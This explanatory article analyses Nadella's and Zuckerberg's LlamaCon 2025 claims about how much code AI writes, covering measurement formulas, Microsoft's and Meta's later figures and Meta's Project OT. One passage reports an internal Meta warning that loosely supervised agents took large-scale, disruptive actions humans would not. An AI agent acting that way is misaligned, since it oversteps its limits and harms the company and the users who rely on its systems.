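# Nadella and Zuckerberg on AI-written code at LlamaCon 2025

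## What Nadella and Zuckerberg said on 29 April 2025

On 29 April 2025, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, estimated that software had written "maybe 20, 30%" of the code in his company's repositories, which store the code for software projects and the history of changes to it. He was answering a question from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, on stage at LlamaCon, a Meta conference in Menlo Park, California. When Nadella asked him the same question, Zuckerberg had no figure for Meta, but said his bet was that AI would do perhaps half of "the development" within about a year.

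Nadella used "software" to mean AI tools built on language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which can produce program code as well as prose. Programmers had already used such tools for several years, and the claims drew attention mostly because of who made them. Microsoft and Meta each employ tens of thousands of software developers, as Benzinga pointed out in its report on the exchange. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, had told analysts the week before that AI was generating just over 30% of Google's code, according to SiliconANGLE's *Satya Nadella says AI is now writing 30% of Microsoft’s code* (2025). SiliconANGLE concluded that Microsoft and Google were roughly level, but added that nobody outside the companies knew how either measured its share.

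That second remark matters more than the first. A figure like Nadella's is an AI code share, the fraction of some body of code that is credited to AI. It has no meaning unless we know which code was counted and what rule was used to assign credit. For example, the rule has to cover a line that an engineer accepts from AI and then half rewrites. Nadella did not state a rule on stage, but he spent most of a minute on other points before giving his number, and those points help considerably in interpreting it.

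### The conference

LlamaCon was Meta's first conference devoted to Llama, its family of openly released language models. In earlier years, Llama had been one of many topics at Connect, Meta's general developer event. Engadget's *LlamaCon 2025 live* (2025) described LlamaCon as smaller and more relaxed than Connect, with a short keynote, a few developer sessions and two staged conversations with Zuckerberg. The main announcement was the Llama API, a service that lets outside programmers build on Meta's models, and Meta announced no new models. According to Winkler's *Meta's LLM conference LlamaCon*, about 30,000 people watched the keynote online, and fewer than 10,000 stayed for the next item.

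The conversation with Nadella closed the day and lasted about half an hour. He was a slightly odd guest, since Microsoft was a major backer of OpenAI, one of Meta's chief rivals in AI. Much of the talk was about open and closed models, and about distillation, which means using a large model to make a smaller, cheaper one. The question about code came up as the two men turned to AI agents.

### Nadella's answer

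Zuckerberg asked whether Nadella had a sense of what percentage of the code "being written inside Microsoft at this point" was produced by AI "as opposed to by the engineers". Taken literally, the question is about new code, meaning code added in a given period.

Nadella began by saying that Microsoft tracked "two sort of things". The first was the accept rate, the fraction of an AI tool's suggestions that engineers keep. He put it at "whatever, 30, 40" percent and said it was "going up monotonically" (without dips). He did not clearly say what the second was.

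Accept rates apply to code completion, or autocomplete, in which a tool suggests the next piece of code as an engineer types, and the engineer either accepts it or keeps typing. This is the oldest current form of AI coding. Ryan Salva, who once led the team behind GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, described the sequence for Communications of the ACM's *Is AI Making Coders Obsolete?*. Grey predictive text in the editor came first, about five years earlier. Then came chat tools that engineers could question, tools that made large edits across several files on request, and most recently agents that work with some autonomy.

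An accept rate is easy to confuse with the share of code written by AI, but the two can differ widely. Suppose an engineer types 900 lines by hand and keeps 35 of the 100 single-line suggestions the tool offers. The accept rate is 35%, but the AI share of the new code is 35 lines out of 935, or less than 4%. The AI share can also be higher than the accept rate if the suggestions are long and the engineer types little. Techzine's headline, *AI writes 30-40% of Microsoft code*, presents the accept rate as the share of code.

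Nadella said the tools handled some programming languages better than others. Python was "fantastic", C# was "pretty good", and C++ "was not that great", although he said Microsoft had since got better at C++ and that code completions had improved as language support grew. He described language support as one of the company's long-standing "big challenges" because a lot of Microsoft's code is still in C++ and C#. Winkler also reports that Nadella said AI is particularly good at generating code for test cases.

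Nadella then turned to code from agents, which he called "sort of nascent". Unlike autocomplete, a coding agent is given a goal and then writes, runs, tests and revises code by itself. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* reported that Zuckerberg made the same distinction in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying he did not mean autocomplete but something "more like you give it a goal, it can run tests". At LlamaCon, Nadella made an exception for greenfield projects, which start with no existing code, and called the level there "very, very high". He gave no number, and it isn't clear whether he meant agents alone or AI tools in general. He immediately qualified this by adding that "nothing is greenfield in many cases".

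Nadella then began, "I would say maybe at this point, the PR", and broke off. A PR, or pull request, is a set of edits that an engineer submits for inclusion in a repository. He may have been about to say what fraction of Microsoft's pull requests involved AI, which would have been yet another measure. Instead he turned to code review, the step in which someone checks a change before it goes in. He said use of AI there was "very high" and use of Microsoft's reviewing agents had increased. An agent can review code without writing any, so heavy use in review does not by itself raise the share of code written by AI.

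Nadella gave his estimate only after listing reasons why no single figure would do. It was a rough guess, given as a range, with "I'd say" and "maybe" before it and "probably" after it. Zuckerberg had asked about code being written, but Nadella answered about code "inside of our repos today" without remarking on the change. Which of the two his estimate could really have measured is a separate question.

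### "In" or "and"

The sentence with the number exists in two versions that differ by one word. One version reads "maybe 20, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today in ...". The other has "and some of our projects" instead of "in some of our projects".

The captions on a clip from The Manila Times' *Meta & Microsoft CEOs discuss AI overtaking software creation* (2025) give the word as "in", as does Shapiro (2025) in *Meta and Microsoft Say AI Will Soon Write Most of Their Code*. Shapiro wrote that article with help from ChatGPT, so its wording may not come from anyone who listened to the remarks. GeekWire (2025), Crouse (2025) in *Microsoft CEO Nadella*, and Mauran in *Mark Zuckerberg wants AI to do half of Meta's coding by 2026* give it as "and".

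If Nadella said "in", his figure of 20–30% covered only some of Microsoft's projects, and the share for the whole company could be much lower. If he said "and", he was claiming that software had written 20–30% of the code across the repositories and more or less all of certain projects. Communications of the ACM followed the second reading and reported that some Microsoft projects were "probably all written by software".

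The grammar supports "and", which gives "are" a plural subject and the word "all" a purpose. But "in" fits the rest of the answer better, because Nadella had just called agent-written code nascent and said that little at Microsoft was greenfield. A project written wholly by software would have been a remarkable announcement in April 2025, and one would expect him to dwell on it, or Zuckerberg to ask which project it was. Instead Nadella went straight on to "What about you guys?" The argument from grammar is also weaker because people speaking off the cuff often get their verbs wrong.

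The captions spell Llama as "Lama", which suggests that a machine made them. Both transcription software and reporters on deadline can get a weak syllable wrong. The full recording, Zuckerberg and Nadella's *Welcome to LlamaCon 2025*, is public, and Marquette University keeps a copy in an archive of Zuckerberg's videos. But neither the archive's entry nor the session's listing on Meta's own site, *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg and Satya Nadella* (2025), has a transcript. Without an official text, the wording remains unsettled. "In" makes the answer more coherent, but that is an inference from context. Quoting the figure as a share of all Microsoft's code assumes that the word was "and".

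### Zuckerberg's answer

Zuckerberg first said that he did not know Meta's figure "off the top of his head", in the words of Engadget's live report. SiliconANGLE wrote that he had no clue.

He then made a remark about autocomplete that is known only from paraphrases. Techzine reported that he found it difficult to say whether AI had merely completed a given piece of code or had written it autonomously. Shapiro reported that he acknowledged much AI coding was still autocomplete. The accounts differ slightly, but both indicate that he distinguished between the two kinds of tool and that this distinction had some bearing on why he gave no number. Techzine itself added that if autocomplete counts, AI has been generating a large part of the world's email for years.

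He may also have mentioned trials of AI on narrower jobs at Meta, such as experiments in how to rank advertisements and posts. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from Techusiness, a channel that re-uploads technology talks and wrote in its summary only that the conversation "likely included" such experiments.

In the rest of his answer, according to the captions, Zuckerberg said "the big one that we're focused on" was "building an AI and a machine learning engineer" to advance the development of Llama itself. Meta was planning a coding agent that could do the work of a machine learning engineer, who builds, trains and tests models, on its next models. He gave a forecast as the reason, hedging it with "I don't know": "Our bet is sort of that in the next year ...". People would do the rest, and AI's share would "just kind of increase from there".

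He hedged repeatedly in that one sentence. He called it a bet, softened that with "sort of", and qualified the timing with "probably", the quantity with "maybe", and nearly all of it with "I don't know". Some published versions omit some of these qualifiers. GeekWire kept "I don't know", Crouse and Communications of the ACM replaced it with an ellipsis, and Mauran's version omitted both it and "probably". No one misquoted him, but each cut makes him sound a little surer than he was.

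"The development" is vague too. The bet came directly after the plan for Llama, so it may have covered only work on Llama, and Mauran noted at the time that the exchange left this unclear. Development can also include testing, experiments and design as well as code. Nadella had estimated how much of Microsoft's existing code came from AI, while Zuckerberg was guessing how future work would be divided between AI and people, so comparing Zuckerberg's half with Nadella's 30% doesn't show that Meta expected to overtake Microsoft.

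GeekWire observed that neither man directly addressed what this might mean for the size of his engineering workforce. Later in the talk, Zuckerberg predicted that every engineer would become "more of like a tech lead", the senior programmer who directs a team, working with a "little army of agents". Nadella was more cautious about the wider economy. He compared AI to electricity, which factories took about 50 years to learn to use well, and said that productivity gains would need changes in management as well as software. Zuckerberg, who had just said that the effects would take many years to play out, replied that companies were investing as though it would not take 50 years, and that he hoped it wouldn't.

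## Nadella's estimate: what it could measure and what Microsoft has said since

Nadella's 20–30% could be a share of all Microsoft's code or of the code it was adding in early 2025, and in either case he may have meant only certain projects. He may also have loosely based the figure on the accept rate he had just mentioned. A share of all the code is the least plausible of these, though it is the most literal reading of "the code that is inside of our repos today".

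### All the code or only the new code

To find AI's share of its existing code, Microsoft would have to determine whether AI wrote each line in its repositories. Much of that code is too old for AI to have written it. Tom Warren of The Verge, in a column that also appears as Digitpatrox's *How Microsoft’s developers are using AI*, reported that Microsoft has over 100,000 repositories and that some of the code is more than 20 years old and still running. *Microsoft helped kick off the AI boom* (Albergotti, 2025) dates the launch of GitHub Copilot to 2022, so AI tools had been adding to this code for about three years by LlamaCon.

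Suppose a repository of 100 million lines gains 10 million a year and loses none. If AI writes 30% of the new lines for two years, it will have written 6 million of the 120 million lines, or 5%. AI would have to write every new line for more than four years to account for 30% of the whole repository.

The result doesn't depend much on the made-up numbers. If the repository grows by 20 million lines a year, AI's share after two years is still under 9%. If engineers delete old lines as fast as new ones come in, keeping the total at 100 million, the share is 6%. Even if the repository doubled in two years, the share would be only 15%. So if AI had written 20–30% of all Microsoft's code by April 2025, it must have been writing a far larger share of the new code, possibly nearly all of it. That is very unlikely, given that Nadella had just called code from agents nascent and said the tools had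 been weak at C++.

The estimate is much more plausible as a share of new code. Microsoft would need to count only the lines engineers added over a period such as the previous month, and how many of those came from AI. Zuckerberg had asked about this share, and 20–30% would put Microsoft close to the 30% that Pichai had just reported for Google. Nadella could easily have said "is inside" when he meant "is going into".

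Nadella may also have meant only some projects, if the disputed word before "some of our projects" was "in". Microsoft would then count the code in a chosen set of repositories, and the difference between existing and new code might disappear. A project that began in 2024 has little or no code from before AI tools. If AI has written a quarter of its lines from the start, a quarter of the code in its repository is AI-written, and Nadella's sentence can be true exactly as he said it.

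We could then learn very little from Nadella's estimate about the company as a whole. For example, if such projects held a tenth of Microsoft's code, and AI wrote 25% of the code in them and 2% of the rest, the AI-written share across the company would be a little over 4%.

### Working back from the accept rate

The accept rate was the only measure that Nadella both said Microsoft tracked and clearly put a number on. That number, 30–40%, is close to his 20–30% estimate for the share of code written by AI, so he may have reached the estimate by lowering the accept rate slightly. That would be a mistake, because the AI share also depends on how much code engineers type by hand.

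If an engineer keeps 3,500 of 10,000 suggested characters, the accept rate is 35%. The AI share of the code is 33% if the engineer also types 7,000 characters, but 10% if the engineer types 31,500 instead.

To convert an accept rate into an AI share, Microsoft would need to know how many characters the tool suggests for each one that engineers type by hand. An accept rate of 30–40% gives an AI share of 20–30% if that ratio is between about 0.6 and 1.4, which isn't unreasonable. Someone at Microsoft may have done this calculation properly, and Nadella may have been remembering the result, but it would cover only autocomplete, for engineers who had it switched on.

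Companies may also count accept rates in suggestions rather than characters. If engineers mostly keep short suggestions and reject long ones, a 35% accept rate means they keep much less than 35% of the suggested text.

### Google's formula

Google had published the kind of definition that Nadella did not give. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) defined the share of code that came from code completion as A / (A + T), where A is the number of characters engineers accept from AI suggestions and T is the number they type by hand. The 33% and 10% in the example above come from this formula.

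In June 2024 they put Google's share at 50%, with an accept rate of 37%. They defined the accept rate as the number of suggestions that engineers accepted, divided by the number that stayed on screen for more than 750 milliseconds while the engineer was not typing. A suggestion that appears briefly in the middle of a word therefore doesn't lower the rate. If the accepted suggestions were about as long as the rejected ones, Google's tool must have been showing engineers roughly 2.7 characters for each one they typed, well above what Nadella's figures would require.

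In October 2024, Pichai said that AI was generating over a quarter of Google's new code. He was very likely using a different measure, perhaps one that included pasted code in the total, because otherwise the AI share had halved in about four months while Google was pushing its engineers to use more AI. Google did not explain the difference. So although a formula for Google was public by the time of LlamaCon, SiliconANGLE was right that outsiders couldn't tell how Google had arrived at Pichai's 30%.

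According to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 50% in late 2025 and about 75% in April 2026. Google has not said how it counts these either. It has reported 50% twice, more than a year apart, presumably measuring different things.

Google has consistently added that engineers review the code. Gergely Orosz, a former Microsoft engineer who writes the software industry newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, thought in 2024 that this was the interesting part. In *The Pulse #113*, he pointed out that Google has very extensive automated testing and still did not let AI-generated code reach users without a human check.

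The formula that Chandra and Tabachnyk published is clear, but it leaves out a lot:

- **Pasted code.** An engineer who asks a chatbot for a function and pastes in the answer adds nothing to A or to T. There is a sensible reason to ignore pasting, since much pasted text is old code on its way from one file to another. But the formula then treats a function from a chatbot as if it did not exist.
- **Later edits and deletions.** The formula counts characters at the moment an engineer accepts them. Suppose an engineer accepts 1,000 characters, types 1,000, and then deletes 800 of the accepted ones. The formula still gives 50%, but AI wrote only 200 of the 1,200 characters that remain, or 17%.
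- **Code from agents.** An agent edits files directly, so there is no suggestion to accept and nobody types. If an engineer accepts 1,000 characters, types 1,000 and has an agent write another 8,000, the formula gives 50% when the true share is 90%.

The formula can therefore be badly wrong in either direction. It was a reasonable measure in mid-2024, when code completion was the most popular use of AI in programming. A company that applied it unchanged in 2026 would leave out most of what its agents wrote.

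### Microsoft's later figures

Three weeks after LlamaCon, Albergotti reported that Nadella had said AI now wrote as much as a third of Microsoft's software. Albergotti was paraphrasing, and he gave no method and did not mention "some of our projects". A third is so close to 30% that Nadella may have been repeating his earlier estimate, so the difference is not good evidence of growth over those three weeks.

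On 2 April 2025, almost four weeks before LlamaCon, Slashdot's *95% of Code Will Be AI-Generated Within Five Years, Microsoft CTO Says* reported a much bolder forecast by Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. TechSpot gave the target date as 2030. Scott was talking about code in general, so his 95% is not a projection from Nadella's 30%. He also said that "authorship is still going to be human", because engineers would still decide what to build and instruct the AI through prompts.

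The next figure for Microsoft itself came in July 2025 from Judson Althoff, the chief commercial officer. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Touts $500 Million AI Savings While Slashing Jobs* (2025) described a presentation he had given that week, citing an unnamed person who knew what he had said. According to Reuters's summary of the Bloomberg report, carried by Allwork.Space, AI had generated 35% of the code for new products, which helped Microsoft launch them faster. Microsoft declined to comment to Reuters.

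Entrepreneur's *Microsoft Executive Says Using AI Has Saved $500 Million in Productivity Costs* then gave the same 35% as a share of "new code at Microsoft", which is a broader category than code for new products. It also includes fixes to existing products such as Windows, and much of Microsoft's programming is work of this kind.

If the Reuters wording is right, Althoff's figure helps interpret Nadella's. AI should do best on new products, since they have the least old code to fit into. A share of 35% there makes 20–30% believable for new code across the company, but very hard to believe for all existing code. The 35% also seems low given Nadella's remark that the level for greenfield projects was "very, very high". Perhaps he meant a smaller and more experimental set of projects, or perhaps few of Microsoft's new products start from nothing.

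Microsoft seems to have stopped giving a number after that. On the October 2025 earnings call, Nadella reported over 26 million users of GitHub Copilot and 500 million pull requests merged on GitHub in a year, but in his prepared remarks he did not give the share of Microsoft's own code written by AI (Microsoft, 2025).

Warren asked about it directly the following month, but Amanda Silver, a vice president in Microsoft's CoreAI division, would not give a figure. She said it was hard to determine how many lines AI had contributed because Microsoft was using it to generate and review code, write tests and deploy the results. Instead, she estimated that AI saved an average of 30 minutes on a simple task, over half a day on a medium one and two weeks on a complex one. Warren suspected that marketing was part of the reason for her refusal, since a number could look embarrassingly low or alarmingly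 high, but he accepted that the counting was difficult. For example, an engineer might submit code with Copilot running in the editor, or paste in code that AI had written elsewhere.

Silver's explanation is fair, but it leaves unclear how Nadella and Althoff arrived at their figures a few months earlier if the lines were so hard to count. Microsoft does not appear to have published a method for the 20–30%, one-third or 35% figures.

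In May 2026, the Miami Herald's *Microsoft CEO sends a blunt message to IT workers* was still repeating "up to 30%" and dated Nadella's remark to "earlier this year", though he had made it more than a year before. The same article reported that Microsoft was cancelling most licences for Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, in the division that makes Windows and Microsoft 365. So some Microsoft engineers had been using a competitor's agent, and a count based on Copilot's records would have missed the code it wrote. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

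Tim Bozarth, a Microsoft vice president who leads the company's work on measuring engineering productivity, objects to counting lines of code. In DX's *How Microsoft sees engineering bottlenecks changing with AI*, he complained that people in 2026 were again talking about lines of code and numbers of pull requests, about 15 years after he had last heard a leader seriously propose such measures. He argues that engineers who know their employer counts lines will produce more lines, good or bad. Microsoft's own framework, Engineering Thrive, measures speed, ease and quality. Bozarth was discussing productivity in general, not Nadella's estimate, but an AI code share is also a count of lines or characters, so his objection applies to it.

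### Agents and the cost of checking

Microsoft's managers said on the October 2026 earnings call that agents had opened more than a third of pull requests on GitHub, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, lists agents' pull requests among the milestones for the GitHub business, next to the growth in what customers spend on agents. This figure doesn't update Nadella's estimate, because it covers everyone who uses GitHub and doesn't give a share for Microsoft's own code. Microsoft owns the site, but programmers everywhere use it, and it already had over 180 million developers a year earlier. The figure also includes every pull request that agents opened, whether or not anyone accepted it, and counts a one-line correction as much as a new program.

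Nadella returned to the subject in an hour-long interview with Orosz, published on 16 November 2026. He seems not to have given a new figure for the share of Microsoft's code written by AI, and talked instead about how the work had changed since autocomplete. He admitted that Claude Code had caught Microsoft off guard in 2025 by moving programming out of the code editor and into the command line, where engineers type instructions instead of code (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella*). He said the editor "kind of faded away" within about six months.

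In Huxiu's *微软CEO 纳德拉深度访谈* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation of the interview, Nadella argued that code has changed from something engineers put in to something the model produces from their requirements, specifications and design documents. As code gets easier to generate, checking it becomes the harder part, because someone still has to establish that the program does what the business needs. He wanted a model from a different family to review the code. If one family both writes and reviews, he said, any problem with its alignment (how well it does what people intend) becomes the company's problem too.

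If Nadella is right about this, the share of code written by AI becomes less informative as it rises. A share of 25% gives some idea of how much typing engineers have been spared, but a share near 100% mostly shows that they have stopped typing. The useful questions then are how much of the code engineers check and how many faults get through.

He gave Windows as an example of the difficulty. AI now finds security flaws so routinely that the Windows team is under heavy pressure to fix them, and the team is setting up a process that generates repairs automatically from crash records. But Windows still has its original build system, which turns source code into a finished product. According to Huxiu, Nadella said the hardest part was getting AI's repairs to fit into that system, rather than getting AI to write them.

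## Zuckerberg's forecast: what it covered and what happened at Meta

Zuckerberg's forecast probably covered only the work on Llama, and Meta does not appear to have published the data that would show whether it came true. Indirect evidence suggests that by mid-2026 AI had a part in more than half of the changes to at least a large portion of Meta's code. But AI was probably doing much less than half of "the development" across the company, if that includes everything from an idea to a working feature.

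### Llama or all of Meta

At LlamaCon, Zuckerberg gave the bet as his reason for building an AI machine learning engineer for Llama. He was more explicit in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel released the same day. When Patel asked about the theory that whoever first automates software engineering and AI research will set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, Zuckerberg called it "pretty compelling". According to Patel's transcript, *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, he said Meta wanted a coding agent and a research agent to advance "Llama research specifically", not a general tool for developers.

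He then guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write "most of the code that's going toward these efforts". "These efforts" most naturally means Llama research, though it could mean the agents themselves. Neither reading includes the code that runs Instagram or WhatsApp, despite the title Patel gave the interview.

The evidence better supports reading Zuckerberg's forecast as being about Llama rather than all of Meta, because he tied it to Llama on both occasions. The broader reading has some support, since Nadella had just given an estimate for Microsoft's repositories and asked about Meta's, so an answer about the whole company would have been natural.

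Zuckerberg bet that AI would do half of development by around the end of April 2026, and guessed that it would write most of the code by some point between then and the end of October. The two predictions are compatible, since AI could do half of the work after 12 months and most of it by 18. The guess is about code and excludes autocomplete, while the bet is about "development", which may cover more than code. The agent Zuckerberg described in his guess would also write better code than "the average very good person on the team".

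Zuckerberg knew that code is only part of the job. He told Patel about an earlier project, which he thought was on Meta's advertising team, to build a system that would go through the company's past ranking experiments and propose new ones. But Meta was already short of computing power and of users to test on, because each test needs hundreds of thousands or millions of people to give a statistically significant result. AI could therefore write all the code for such experiments without speeding them up much. The team also had more good ideas than it could try, so AI's ideas would help only if they were better than the ones already at the front of the queue.

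### Goals and output

In March 2026, Business Insider reported on an internal Meta document setting goals for AI use. According to The Week, Meta wanted 65% of the engineers in its creation organisation to write more than 75% of their committed code (code saved to a repository) using AI. SightsIn Plus gave the deadline as the first half of 2026 and described the code as "AI-assisted".

If the organisation only just met this goal, all its engineers wrote equal amounts of code, and the other 35% never used AI, then AI-assisted code would make up 65% × 75%, or just under 49%, of the total. Some of the other engineers would surely have used AI too, so meeting the goal would probably have put the share above half. But code counts as AI-assisted if it was written with an AI tool in use, however much of it the tool produced. An engineer might type 60 lines of a change, have an agent write the other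 40, and count all 100 as AI-assisted. Meta doesn't seem to have said whether the engineers reached the 65% goal.

The goal most relevant to the narrow reading was for AI to assist with 50–80% of coding by February 2026 in Meta's Scalable Machine Learning organisation, which works on AI models and infrastructure. Meta told Business Insider that it was not tracking this goal with metrics, so it may not know whether the organisation met it.

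Other goals in the document covered engineers' use of AI tools. For the last quarter of 2025, Meta wanted 80% of mid-level and senior engineers to adopt tools such as its own DevMate and Metamate or Google's Gemini. According to a note in the document, the focus was "tool adoption" rather than raising the share of code written by AI.

On its January 2026 earnings call, Meta reported a different measure, output per engineer, which had risen 30% since the start of 2025. Output from the heaviest users of AI coding tools had risen 80% in a year, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026). Zuckerberg said on the same call that 2026 would be the year "AI starts to dramatically change the way that we work".

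If engineers still produced as much without AI as before and AI supplied all of the increase, its share of output would be 0.3 out of 1.3, or 23%. For the heavy users, it would be 0.8 out of 1.8, or 44%. The real share could be far higher, because engineers can also have AI write code they used to type themselves, which raises its share even if output doesn't grow. It could also be lower if output grew for other reasons; for example, the heavy users may be unusually keen engineers whose output would have risen anyway.

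The only figure that looks like a direct measure of AI's share comes from outside Meta. LinearB, a software vendor, reported in an article about James Everingham that agents on Meta's DevMate platform "eventually submitted 50% of all code changes". Everingham used to run Meta's internal developer tools organisation and now heads Guild.ai, an AI agent company, so he was in a position to know but has a commercial interest in agents. The figure counts code changes rather than lines of code.

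### Project OT

Katie Paul of Reuters published the fullest account of Meta's experience with agents, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, on 26 August 2026. She drew on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings and interviews with more than 20 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*.

Meta's leaders drew up the plan in January 2026 at Zuckerberg's compound in Hawaii and called it Project OT, for Organisation Transformation. AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller teams would oversee it. *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an internal playbook for replacing product teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people. Engineers and designers would both get the title "builder". By June, at least 11 units had moved to pods.

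Paul reported that executives had explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60% in two waves, in May and November. Some people would move to new units and others would lose their jobs. One human resources executive expected the layoffs to match or exceed Meta's cuts of about 25% three years earlier.

On the night of 19 May, hours before the first wave of layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second. Meta still laid off 10% of its employees the next day. By then, many employees were convinced that Meta was using its AI projects partly to replace them. TechSpot reported that they were also angry about a plan to record their keystrokes and mouse movements as training data for agents. Internal data meanwhile suggested that agents had not brought the productivity gains Meta hoped for.

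Meta confirmed that it had asked some teams to work through scenarios involving redeployments, closed vacancies and cuts, but said it had never planned to lay off 60% of its whole workforce. Reuters had reported 60% as the upper end for individual teams, including people who would move elsewhere, so Meta didn't quite deny the report.

A plan for four people to do the work of ten only makes sense if AI can do about 60% of that work. Zuckerberg's decision to drop the plan is therefore some evidence that AI was not doing half of Meta's development in May 2026. The evidence is fairly weak because a staff revolt is reason enough to stop layoffs, whatever the agents can do.

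### More code, somewhat more features

The investigation also brought out four internal figures, each a comparison with a year earlier:

| Measure | Change | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% | 3.20 |
| New or improved features that reached users | +36% | 1.36 |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% | 1.40 |
| Time employees spent responding to incidents | +70% | 1.70 |

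The first two come from a post that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wrote in early June. The incident figures come from other internal posts, and Meta declined to comment on them.

Dividing 3.2 by 1.36 gives about 2.35, so Meta was making over twice as many internal code changes as before for each feature that reached users. Cornelißen concludes that Meta had been measuring the wrong thing, and that much of the effort had moved from writing code to reviewing it, verifying it and dealing with incidents. That may well be right, but the ratio is weak evidence for it. The code changes were to internal platforms and infrastructure, and a change to a storage system, for example, isn't expected to appear to users as a feature. Some of that work may pay off later. Agents may also divide work more finely than people do. If an agent submits 300 lines as three changes where an engineer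 would have submitted one, the count triples without any more code being written.

The advertising experiments suggest another explanation. If Meta's capacity to test new features grew by only a third, the number of features would grow much more slowly than the amount of code, even if all the code were excellent.

The incident figures look less alarming beside the growth in code. Incidents rose to 1.4 times their earlier level and changes to 3.2 times, so incidents per change fell by about 56%. Incidents per feature were nearly flat, and each incident took about 21% more staff time. The total still matters to users, and 40% more major incidents is a bad result for any company. But the figures don't show that the average AI-assisted change was more dangerous than the average change a year earlier. It is also hard to know how much the 70% increase in time spent on incidents affected Meta. If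 employees had previously spent 2% of their hours on incidents, they were now spending 3.4%. If they had spent 15%, they were now spending over a quarter.

Besides AI, staffing changes are a possible cause. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, points out that Meta laid off about 10% of its engineers in May and, around the same time, moved another 20–30% of those in infrastructure and product teams to AI training work. He talked to teams that lost the engineers who knew their systems best. Such a team would probably have more failures and take longer to fix them even if it used no AI.

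The dates help a little in separating these explanations. In March, two months before the layoffs, infrastructure teams reported "reliability warning signs" from the surge in AI-generated code. In April, an internal post warned that agents without enough supervision were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". So AI very likely caused some of the incidents. But the April warning was about what agents did rather than the quality of the code they wrote. Code quality wasn't the problem in the best-known failure either. In June, hackers used Meta's AI support bot to take over prominent Instagram accounts, including the dormant account of the Obama White House. Orosz says they only had to ask the bot to change the email address on the account. The bot had too much authority, regardless of who wrote its code. The published figures aren't detailed enough to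 determine how much of the 40% to blame on AI.

In July, Zuckerberg acknowledged that agents had not "accelerated" as quickly as expected and predicted more benefits within three to six months, according to TechSpot. He was more positive in Meta's third-quarter 2026 results release in October, saying "we're seeing velocity across the board", but that remark included no measurement.

### Grading the forecast

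Without a published figure for AI's share, any assessment of Zuckerberg's forecast depends on inference. It also depends on whether we count code that AI helped with, code that AI wrote, or development as a whole.

For AI-assisted code across Meta, Zuckerberg's forecast probably came true on time, or at most a month or two late. Bosworth's figure is the best evidence. Suppose Meta's engineers made 100 changes to internal platforms in the earlier period and 320 a year later. If AI had no part in half of the 320, engineers made 160 changes without it, 60% more than the total a year earlier. That is hard to believe when Meta was pressing its engineers to use AI. If they made no more than 100 without it, AI had a part in at least 69%. This isn't proof, because ordinary scripts can also produce changes in bulk and the figure doesn't cover the code for Meta's apps, but it is consistent with LinearB's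 50%.

Whether AI wrote half of the code is less clear. If agents made all 220 extra changes and averaged 40 lines per change, while the engineers' 100 changes averaged 100 lines, AI wrote 47% of the lines. If the agents' changes were slightly longer, the share would pass half. Outsiders can't count the lines, though Meta presumably could.

Zuckerberg's bet looks wrong if it meant that AI would do half of all development at Meta. If AI had done half and people had contributed as much as before, the number of features would have doubled. It rose 36%, which puts AI's share at about 26% if people's contribution stayed the same, or 41% if it fell by a fifth. This estimate is crude because features differ in size and some development never leads to one, but it is consistent with Zuckerberg's remark in July.

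Individual projects may have gone much further. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Meta Built Forum With AI-Native Engineering*, describe how a small team at Meta used agents to build Forum, an app for Facebook groups, from scratch. The aim was for an agent to plan, write, build, test and correct the code by itself, while an engineer set the goal, stepped in if the agent drifted, and approved the result. The engineers called this way of working a target, even though Forum was the kind of greenfield project that Nadella thought suited AI best. Some stages ran autonomously, but others still needed an engineer in every round, and an engineer signed off everything that shipped. The engineers judged success by changes that passed tests and survived review, not by the amount of code. Guo and colleagues also found that an agent fails on ambiguities that an engineer would resolve by intuition,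 so people had to put more work into precise specifications, a part of development that a count of AI-written lines would miss.

The narrow reading of Zuckerberg's forecast is more likely, but there is very little evidence of whether the forecast came true in that sense. Meta's newest models in 2026 were called Muse, not Llama, so the fair test is the code for Meta's main language models under either name. The goal of 50–80% AI assistance in Scalable Machine Learning shows that managers thought half was achievable by February, but Meta wasn't measuring it.

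In the summer of 2026, Maher Saba, who ran Meta's Applied AI Engineering organisation, asked engineers across the company to make at least one code change a week with MetaCode, the in-house coding agent. The Information reported that they were to correct its mistakes and submit the corrections, which Meta would use to train its next model. The low target is only weak evidence that agents were not yet writing most of Meta's code, because engineers could have been using other agents and Saba's purpose was to collect training data.

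Zuckerberg's guess to Patel is even harder to grade. AI may well have been writing most of the code for Meta's models by October 2026, given that Anthropic said in September that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code. It is less clear whether Meta's agent wrote better code than a very good engineer on the team. The corrections show that MetaCode still made mistakes worth fixing, but very good engineers do too, and Meta has not published a comparison of the two.

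## How the press and software engineers received the claims

Most reports of the LlamaCon conversation presented Nadella's guess as a firm figure for all of Microsoft, and many presented Zuckerberg's bet as a prediction about all of Meta's code. Engineers who commented online were mostly sceptical, though they disagreed about what was wrong with Nadella's figure. Over the following year, journalists and commentators cited the figure when discussing Microsoft's layoffs and faults in Windows, but none showed that AI-written code had caused either.

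### From a guess to a headline

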